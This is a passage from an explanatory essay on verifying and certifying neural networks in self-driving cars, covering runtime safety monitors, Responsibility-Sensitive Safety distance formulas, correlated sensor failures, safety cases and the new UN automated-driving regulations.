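Levy and Perl acknowledge that a material change in conditions invalidates the certificate. Suppose a detector fails on one image in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If 1 per cent of the certification images are foggy, the average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. In a month when 30 per cent of images are foggy, it rises to about 31 in 10,000, although the network hasn't changed.

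*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) weakens the assumption about conditions by requiring only the mean and covariance of the inputs (their averages, spreads and correlations). It bounds the average violation in the worst cases, say the worst 5 per cent, for every distribution with that mean and covariance. The guarantee holds if only the shape of the distribution changes, but not if fog changes the average brightness. The paper's control example has two state variables, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a camera image.

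### Whether a driving licence is enough

Perhaps it is unreasonable to demand more of a network than of human drivers, who can't specify what a pedestrian looks like either and are licensed after a test that usually lasts less than an hour. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) holds that a classifier should ideally give the labels a person would. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* adds that anyone can spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

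But a driving test works because the examiner can assume, for example, that a candidate who stops for one pedestrian would also recognise a man in a wheelchair, a child in fancy dress, or the same pedestrian with the sun slightly lower. The candidate has been recognising people since infancy, in much the same way as the examiner. The stop-sign result suggests that a network's success with one pedestrian doesn't justify the same assumptions. Unlike a fault in one driver's eyesight, a fault in a network also affects every car that uses it.

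The safety record of a large fleet supports the opposing view much better than the analogy with a licence does. Waymo's cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, without a complete specification of what their cameras should recognise. A developer therefore doesn't need such a specification to show that its service is safer than human driving on average. But an authority doesn't have that evidence when it first decides whether to allow the cars on the road.

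Salay and colleagues would require a complete specification only where engineers can write one. For functions that depend on perception, they would instead require partial specifications, rules about what the training data must cover, and protection against the remaining errors, such as a second pedestrian detector trained on different data.

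## Safety layers around a learned component

A second pedestrian detector is one example of a broader design called runtime assurance. A learned planner that nobody can prove safe proposes what the car should do, and a simpler component accepts, corrects or replaces each proposal. Engineers then need a safety proof only for the simpler component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design as a complement to testing, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

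### Propose, check, replace

In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. It did not need information about the cause of the dive. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount the incident in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* and explain how the same arrangement can guard against errors by a neural network.

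A safety layer can consist of a monitor and a backup controller. In Simplex, the original version, an alarm from the monitor switches control from the planner to a backup that engineers have already proved safe. Traditionally the backup then keeps control, so a single alarm could leave a car driving in its most cautious mode for the rest of the journey. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back to the planner. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe.

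The monitor has to act before a crash becomes unavoidable. A car heading towards a wall 60 centimetres away at 160 km/h hasn't crashed yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore keeps the car within a safe set, which contains only states from which the car can avoid a collision indefinitely. The proof that the monitor does this doesn't depend on how the planner works, so a developer can retrain the planner without repeating the proof.

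A safety layer also ranks objectives. Hobbs and colleagues want it to keep the system safe first, then stay as close to the planner's command as safety allows. This is a lexicographic order with two ranks, and engineers prove only that the system satisfies the upper one. If the upper rank covers only collisions, the planner still decides everything else. Such a layer would probably not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because the cars were not about to hit anything.

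### A safe distance to the car ahead

To build a monitor, engineers need a precise definition of "safe". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a definition called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers work at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas, and the simplest rule is not to hit someone from behind.

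The formula for that rule assumes the worst behaviour it considers reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes at up to b_f. The rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_r or harder. If the rear car starts at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

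Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, it reaches 31.5 metres per second before it starts to brake.

| Rear car's braking | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Front car's stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
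| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 124.0 m | 56.3 m | 83 m |
| 6 m/s² | 15.4 m | 82.7 m | 56.3 m | 42 m |

The longer gap allows for gentler braking or a wet road, but it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with 83-metre gaps and 2,300 with 42-metre gaps. Other drivers will also move into an 83-metre gap, and each time the automated car has to slow down to restore it.

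The assumed maximum braking of the front car involves the same trade-off. If the rear car assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would have to stay 139 metres behind, given the gentler braking rate for the rear car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the figures. But if a regulator chooses 8 metres per second squared and the front car brakes at 10, the front car stops in 11 metres less than assumed, and a car following exactly 42 metres behind could hit it at up to 42 km/h.

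### What the proof covers

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead works by induction. Two cars can't collide unless the gap first becomes unsafe. When it does, the rear car must brake after its response time, and the definition of a safe gap ensures that it can stop without touching the front car. The rear car keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops first, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

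*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this kind of argument in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The paper proved that the following-distance model avoids collisions, and compiled the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

The result still assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the limit, that the rear car's brakes deliver at least the deceleration used in the formula, and that the measured gap and speeds are right. If the perception network misses the car ahead, the system can't check the gap to it.

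RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. A car in the middle lane with traffic on all sides cannot avoid a crash if a neighbouring car swerves into it. Both the RSS guarantee and the UN draft's duty not to cause a collision allow crashes that are someone else's fault. RSS's fifth rule partly makes up for this by requiring a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

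RSS has a separate formula for vehicles approaching each other, which applies when the car crosses the line to pass the broken-down van. Suppose the car and an oncoming motorcycle are both doing 50 km/h, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The motorcycle, in its proper lane, brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the car, in the wrong lane, brakes at 6. The smallest safe distance between them is 64 metres. That distance only allows both to stop before they meet, so the car needs more room to finish passing the van.

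RSS also lets a car assume limits on how hidden road users move, because a car that had to allow for a vehicle approaching at any speed from behind every building could never join a main road. For example, the car may assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not jump out. A proof that uses this assumption would not have covered the child whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica. But the limits can vary by place, so a regulator could require more cautious assumptions near schools.

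### Correcting a command gradually

A Simplex monitor leaves the planner alone until the last moment and then hands over to the backup. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is zero or more in every state where the system may start.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- B never falls faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does.

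If all three hold, B can approach zero but never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary van and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. Let B be the distance to the van minus this stopping distance, and suppose the filter allows B to fall each second by at most half its current value. The table gives the highest acceleration the filter permits at that speed.

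| Distance to van | B | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 80 m | 4 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

If the planner proposes to hold speed when the vehicle is 70 metres from the van, the filter changes the command to braking at 2 metres per second squared, the closest permitted command. A Simplex switch would wait until the vehicle was 50 metres away and then brake as hard as possible. The filter is gentler on passengers and on the driver behind, but it overrides more proposals, including some from a planner that would have braked a second later.

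Researchers disagree about whether switching or filters give smoother behavior. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, in which control flips back and forth at the edge of the safe set, and say filters avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter as a drawback of filters. They criticize Simplex for giving the planner only as much freedom as the backup's proven region allows, and they enlarge that region for a mobile robot by switching between several backups.

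### Keeping a way out

Barrier functions are hard to find in scenes with many road users. Instead, the car can calculate a fallback manoeuvre as it drives and check that it would work. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car takes the next step of its preferred plan only if a safe fallback would still exist afterwards. The fallback must avoid every position that other road users could reach by then. If the car can't find such a fallback, it carries out the one it found a step earlier.

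The car therefore always has a way out, if it started with one and the calculation covers everything other people might do. But any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line, so a car that allowed for every possible movement could hardly use a two-way road. In practice, the method covers only movements that traffic rules permit, and its guarantee lapses when someone breaks those rules, for example when a motorcyclist comes round the bend well above the speed limit.

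According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier methods check collision risk, the space other road users could occupy, road boundaries and whether a fallback exists, but they mostly don't check whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. A car stopped behind the van could therefore pass every check while waiting indefinitely.

### Checking a learned certificate on the way

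Engineers can also train a network to act as the barrier function when they can't find a formula for one. They then have to prove that the network is a valid barrier, which brings back the difficulties of verifying networks offline. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking the relevant part of the network during operation instead of the whole network in advance.

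The test case was one satellite approaching another, described by six numbers for its relative position and velocity. An offline verifier took 50 seconds to verify a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It had not produced a result after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If the region includes no unsafe state, the satellite carries on. Otherwise its safety depends on the barrier, so the monitor checks the barrier's conditions near the edge where B is zero. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so the monitor can check one linear piece at a time, then its neighbours. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

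These checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. The satellite received a new command every 100 milliseconds. The monitor also found faults in the network on which the offline verifier had failed. It found them in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

The guarantee requires every check to finish before the next command, and an average checking time doesn't show that. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks need more computation near the edge of the safe region, and that a fail-safe triggered there may come too late. A run without warnings is evidence only about the states the satellite could have reached on that run. On a road, the monitor would need many more than six numbers to describe the other road users, and all of those numbers would come from perception.

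### A table of the network's mistakes

If engineers already know the right answer for every input they care about, they can store the network's mistakes and correct them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Their networks, like the aircraft networks that Reluplex checked, are meant to compress a very large table of advice.

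The researchers divided each input into a grid of values and ran the networks on every combination. Wherever a network's advice differed from the original table's, they stored the correct advice in a small lookup table, which they call a safety net. In operation, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
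|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Combined size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Time per answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

A purely table-based system would need at least 4 GiB, while the avionics computer Christensen and colleagues use for comparison has 512 MB. The aircraft needs new advice only once a second, so speed is not a problem. The scheme gives correct answers even with a poor network, because the safety net becomes larger.

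The 100 per cent agreement applies only to the grid points. The software rounds a real encounter to the nearest point, and the grid has only 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at one fixed speed. Covering the full range of conditions would take roughly 1.2 billion points for each turning network, compared with 54,000 in the study. Even where the advice matches the original table, it is safe only if the table's advice is safe.

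The method could suit a small driving component, such as a network that uses a gap and two speeds to set the following distance. It can't correct a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a table of the right answers for every camera image.

### When both layers miss the same thing

All these methods depend on the monitor's information about the road. *Argus* (2025) points out that earlier methods for correcting trajectories assumed perfect perception. If the monitor takes its list of objects from the network that feeds the planner, a van that the network misses will be missing from the input to both.

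Suppose a network misses 1 stationary vehicle in 1,000, and a monitor with its own sensor misses 1 per cent of the vehicles that the network missed. Together they miss 1 in 100,000. Now suppose 20 per cent of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as thick spray from a lorry. The monitor then misses all of those vehicles and 1 per cent of the others, which is 20.8 per cent of the vehicles that the network missed. Together they now miss about 1 in 4,800.

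Improving the monitor hardly helps here. Even if it failed only from shared causes, the joint failure rate would still be 1 in 5,000. Cutting the shared causes from 20 to 2 per cent would bring the joint failure rate to about 1 in 34,000, so a different type of sensor may help more than a better version of the same one.

To address sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then validate a rate of one death in a billion hours. In the simplest case, two independent subsystems that each fail once in about 30,000 hours would fail together roughly once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's warning about assuming independence applies here too.

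Engineers can measure how often a monitor misses the same cases as the network by running it on 1,000 cases that the network missed. An independent monitor would miss about 10 of them, and the monitor whose misses share causes with the network's would miss about 208. The cases have to come from the conditions the car will meet, because a test without spray can't show that spray defeats both the network and the monitor.

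### A monitor with its own eyes

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) describes a monitor that finds obstacles in lidar data without any learned component. Its geometric method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.2 metres for b, the monitor would detect anything at least 70 centimetres tall up to 50 metres away. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from up to 78 km/h, so the monitor's detection range also limits how fast the car can safely drive.

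The monitor detects obstacles without identifying them, so it can't tell a child from a rubbish bag. Its proof assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still or move away. The proof therefore covers the van but not a pedestrian crossing the road.

Bansal and colleagues also work out which learned information the monitor may use. They prove that the guarantee fails if the monitor shares an input with the obstacle network, such as the output of a learned preprocessing step, because a fault in that input can cause errors in both. They allow the monitor to use lane markings from a separate branch of the driving network, so that it can ignore obstacles outside the car's path.

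Their proof for this case covers failures of obstacle detection while lane detection works. The separate branches can still fail together because both receive the same camera images. If low sun hides the van and shifts the detected lane markings, the monitor may place the van in the next lane and not brake for it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is riskier than the earlier one when both branches fail, but they accept this risk to reduce needless braking.

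### Braking for nothing

A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, a car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would brake needlessly about 360 times a day, and some of those cars would have another vehicle close behind.

The designers of Auto GCAS took false alarms so seriously that they ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find the latest acceptable moment to intervene, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. An Auto GCAS intervention counts as justified only if it comes within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

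The developer of a driverless car may be tempted to weaken a safety layer that keeps interrupting journeys, even though there is no pilot who might find the interruptions annoying. Uber did something similar when it delayed hard braking in its Tempe test car to reduce false alarms.

Bansal and colleagues reduce interventions in two ways. The earlier version of their monitor fully stopped the car for any obstacle the network had missed, wherever it was. The new one brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. It can also send the planner the position of a missed obstacle so that the planner can propose a new trajectory before the backup takes over. The end-to-end network they tested couldn't accept this information, so they tried the second method with a different planner.

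### When stopping is not safe

Auto GCAS can rely on one manoeuvre because the air above a diving jet is nearly always empty. The closest equivalent for a car is to stop. Hobbs and colleagues give a vehicle at rest in a safe location as an example of a safe end state, but a motorway lane or a railway crossing is not a safe location.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that checks trajectories from a learned planner and looks for a recovery manoeuvre if none passes. If no recovery manoeuvre passes either, the car brakes as a last resort. The paper acknowledges that this braking has not passed the check and lacks the assurance of a verified trajectory.

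The best remedy is to avoid situations without a safe fallback. If a car meets a motorcycle when it is halfway past the van, it can't protect the rider by stopping, because it would be standing in the rider's lane. The layer has to reject the manoeuvre before the car pulls out, unless the car can see far enough to finish passing or get back behind the van. If the van has broken down just before a blind bend, the car may never be able to see that far, and it will have to wait until someone moves the van or directs the traffic.

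## Certification and the safety case

A manufacturer that has simulated its car, proved a few properties of its networks and added a monitor still has to persuade someone else that the car is acceptably safe. To do this for ordinary software, engineers follow ISO 26262 in cars and DO-178C in aircraft. Both standards assume that people wrote the software and that other people can read it.

### From a requirement to a line of code

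Both standards set levels according to how much harm a failure could do, and require more evidence at the more serious levels. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. ISO 26262 has four, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. The ASIL depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could prevent it.

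Suppose an emergency brake must come on if an obstacle is too close and the car is moving towards it, or if the driver presses the pedal. Engineers link this requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check it. The links run both ways, so a reviewer can trace any line back to the requirement it implements. Reviewers also read the code to check that it does what the requirement specifies and nothing else.

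Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. A strict version, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A braking decision with three true-or-false conditions has eight possible combinations, but four tests can be enough to meet this requirement.

| Test | Obstacle too close | Moving towards it | Pedal pressed | Brake |
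|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | on |
| 2 | no | yes | no | off |
| 3 | yes | no | no | off |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in distance, tests 1 and 3 only in direction, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal. DO-178C requires this coverage at level A, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D. If tests derived from the requirements don't exercise some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something no requirement calls for.

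No practical amount of testing could confirm that flight controls fail at most once in a billion hours, so authorities accept the software if it was developed carefully enough, even though its failure rate hasn't been measured.

The record mostly supports certifying aircraft software under DO-178. Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software certified under the standard. That claim does not cover crashes in which the software met flawed requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor.

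### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A pedestrian detector also has code, but most of it multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behaviour depends on perhaps 5 million weights set during training. If the developer requires the detector to recognise wheelchair users, engineers can't fully specify what a wheelchair user looks like in pixels or point to the weights that implement the requirement.

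Structural coverage is too easy to achieve for a neural network, because processing one photograph runs essentially every line of the code. The ReLU function treats positive and negative numbers differently, but one photograph produces thousands of neuron inputs, which will almost certainly include both. A single test can therefore give complete coverage of a useless detector. Engineers could instead count how many neurons the tests activate, but a set of tests might activate all of them without including a wheelchair user.

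Reviewing a network's weights doesn't show what it has learned to detect. Reading 5 million weights at one per second would take 58 days, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the network detects people or the stripes of the crossing where people usually stand.

Changes to a neural network are also harder to check. When engineers correct a fault in ordinary code, they can use the links between requirements, code and tests to find which tests to repeat. Retraining a network can change every weight, so making a detector better at detecting wheelchair users might make it worse at detecting cyclists. Engineers therefore have to renew all their evidence about the network.

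According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have fitted some learned components into the conventional aviation process, including one that classifies runway signs, but only up to design assurance level C. They cite a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level. Their own lookup table for correcting a collision-avoidance network is a partial exception. The original table of advice is a complete specification at its grid points, so checking the network against every entry counts as exhaustive verification at those points.

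### What developers offer instead

Newer standards and guidance replace the missing links with evidence about the data, the development process and the network's measured performance.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full ISO standard |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including cars | Third edition published in 2023; voluntary |
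| AMLAS | Machine-learning components of autonomous systems | Published in 2021; voluntary |
| EASA concept paper | AI in aviation | Second issue published in 2024; guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | AI in aviation | Still forthcoming when Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2026 |

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety lifecycle to data. Developers set requirements for a data set, check that the data meet them, and maintain the evidence after the car goes on sale. One requirement might be 2,000 images of wheelchair users, a quarter of them taken at night. This restores some traceability, because a reviewer can link the requirement to a safety requirement and count the images, but the count doesn't show what the network learned from them.

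UL 4600 sets criteria for the safety case, including which hazards it must address and how an independent assessor should examine it, but sets no pass mark for driving. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service.

Choosing a useful indicator takes some work. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested several on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a crash and a stretch of normal driving, the researchers could identify the crash from the distance to the vehicle ahead about 88 per cent of the time, and from the time to collision about 83 per cent of the time. The recordings were of human drivers, however, and following distance would reveal little about a detector that misses pedestrians.

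AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and the part of the safety argument that uses it. For example, they must argue that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they must verify the network on data not used to develop it. The university also publishes SACE, which provides similar argument patterns for a whole autonomous system.

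EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes a W-shaped process for developing learned components. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, so engineers check the trained network once after training and again when it runs on the aircraft's hardware.

Christensen and colleagues report that EASA also wants numerical limits on how much worse the network could perform on new data, and verification against a formal specification. Such verification suits a collision-avoidance table much better than a network that processes camera images. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983 to give the industry a common process. Researchers have already structured a certification argument for an aircraft neural network around the standard's draft objectives.

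### One branch for a pedestrian detector

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Suppose a car drives itself in a city at up to 50 km/h, and its developer claims that it poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians. One of the narrower claims is that, in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters with a visible pedestrian, the camera system detects the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

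The developer first has to define "in time". A car at 50 km/h that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop. The developer therefore requires the detector to report the pedestrian in three consecutive images by the time she is 25 metres away. If she is visible from 40 metres, the camera takes about ten images before that point, so the detector can miss several and still meet the requirement.

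| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A report at 25 metres is early enough | Stopping calculation and brake tests | The brakes work as well in service |
| The detector's failure rate on encounters like those tested is below 1 in 1,000 | No late reports in 3,000 recorded encounters | The labels are right |
| The tested encounters represent those the car will meet | Sampling plan; counts by light, weather and type of pedestrian | The counts include every difference that matters |
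| The car runs the network that engineers tested | Matching outputs on a sample of images | The outputs also match on other images |

If the encounters are a random sample, the 3/n bound supports the claimed failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. The labels are more doubtful, because if labellers overlook a pedestrian in dark clothes, the test omits an encounter in which the network may well have failed too.

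The weakest inference is that the tested encounters represent those the car will meet. Suppose wheelchair users appear in 0.5 per cent of encounters, so the test includes 15 of them. A detector that missed 18 per cent of wheelchair users would still have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 15. Those misses would add only 0.9 failures per 1,000 encounters overall, so the claim about 999 in 1,000 could still be true.

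To support the same claim for wheelchair users alone, the developer would need 3,000 encounters with them and no failures. Random sampling would require 600,000 encounters in total to collect that many. The developer could stage them on a test track, but would then have to argue that volunteers on a track look enough like people on a busy street. Someone would also have to think of testing for wheelchair users, and for every other group the detector might miss.

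The branch above this one is also hard to support with test data. If the developer relies on a lidar monitor to catch 99 per cent of the pedestrians that the camera misses, confirming that rate would take about 300 camera misses, with the monitor catching the pedestrian every time. The camera test produced no misses, so it provides no evidence about the monitor. If the camera misses one pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 misses would take about 300,000 encounters.

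### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No 26, which the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026, make the safety case central to assessing an automated driving system (ADS). Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). EU law already combines tests with documentation because these systems are complex, according to the text of the European Commission's 2022 rules (EUR-Lex).

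According to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq, the manufacturer must maintain an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS, and its obligations extend to suppliers. The system covers how the company finds hazards, decides whether a release is safe and acts on reports from the road. The fatal crash in Uber's test programme in Tempe shows why an authority would want to audit such a system. The American safety board listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors.

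The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the automated driving system presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads. Authorities can therefore compare results across the three methods, but all of them may omit the same rare situation involving a pedestrian.

After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Mondaq's examples of reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. They don't include traffic violations without a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus, so an authority would need to check whether the full reporting rules cover such violations.

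The rules also assume that an ADS does not learn in the vehicle while driving. If it did, 10,000 cars could become 10,000 slightly different systems, and a safety case written for one version would soon no longer describe any of them. Manufacturers may still collect data from their cars, retrain a network centrally and send out an update.

How much scrutiny each update needs is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the carmakers' association OICA supported the UN working party's view that a new version of AI software relevant to approval should need its own approval. A company that updates its cars every six weeks would then need almost nine approvals a year. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a manufacturer manages its data, training and changes, partly to avoid re-approving model updates. This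 would be faster, but a manufacturer with a sound process could still release a faulty update.

Regulation No 185 also needs correcting, because the UK has found requirements with no matching assessment and assessments that match no requirement. The official guidance will arrive after the regulation is due to take effect. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

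### End-to-end systems

End-to-end systems are harder to fit into these procedures. In October 2026, Japan told the UN drafting group it was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed that the group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. The agenda for the group's December meeting in The Hague includes end-to-end systems and safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

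Driver-assistance systems have a similar problem under UN Regulation No 171. A presentation hosted by the European Commission argues that end-to-end versions may not meet every requirement because engineers can't always hold them to specific limits and tests may not be repeatable. It points to the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the EU's approval law. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as the rules would otherwise require, and the first approval applies only in the country that grants it. An exemption therefore depends even more on the manufacturer's argument, because the authority has waived the rule it would normally apply.

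### Approval before sale or afterwards

The EU and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall later. Regulation No 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval. GTR No 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China.

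Countries that apply Regulation No 185 recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's assessment of a safety case can give a manufacturer access to many markets. This spares the other countries from repeating the work, but it also lets a manufacturer look for a lenient authority. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence would also bind countries that only receive approvals. The UK replied that they would bind only the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals.

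The UK and its approval agency have raised the possibility of approving an ADS separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers, and an authority would not have to assess the same software repeatedly. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and responsibility for a fault could be unclear. The safety of an ADS also depends on the vehicle it controls. A system designed for braking at 6 metres per second squared may be unsafe in a van that can manage only 5.

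Countries in the 1998 agreement can adapt GTR No 26. Transport Canada says it may adjust the text to fit Canadian law, and China told the UN working party that its own regulation would build on the GTR with more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving and has listed safety cases as a possible chapter. It is taking comments until July 2027.

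### When the rules take effect

Reports give different dates for entry into force, partly because they treat the two regulations as one. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the framework would enter into force in about a month, while The Korea Herald quoted a UN official who expected January 2027.

Regulation No 185 should enter into force on about 30 January 2027, six months after the United Nations notice of 30 July 2026, unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object within that period. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those supported the regulation.

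By contrast, the June vote formally established GTR No 26, and national lawmaking comes afterwards, under the process described in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). Mondaq expected the GTR to take effect about a month after formal notification, which may explain the date in UN News. But manufacturers don't have to follow it until a country adopts it. A country that decides it can't adopt the GTR must tell the forum why.

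### Whether manufacturers can judge their own case

Supporters of safety cases argue that regulators can't write a fixed test for every kind of automated vehicle. A robotaxi that uses lidar and a motorway lorry that relies on cameras face different hazards, and in a safety case each developer can explain how it deals with its own. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick researcher who worked on the UN rules, calls this approach a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. The motoring federation FIA also welcomed the rules, but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

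The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the claims, chooses the evidence and wants the system to be judged safe. In the pedestrian example, the developer could report the overall rate of 999 in 1,000 without mentioning wheelchair users. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also found little good evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

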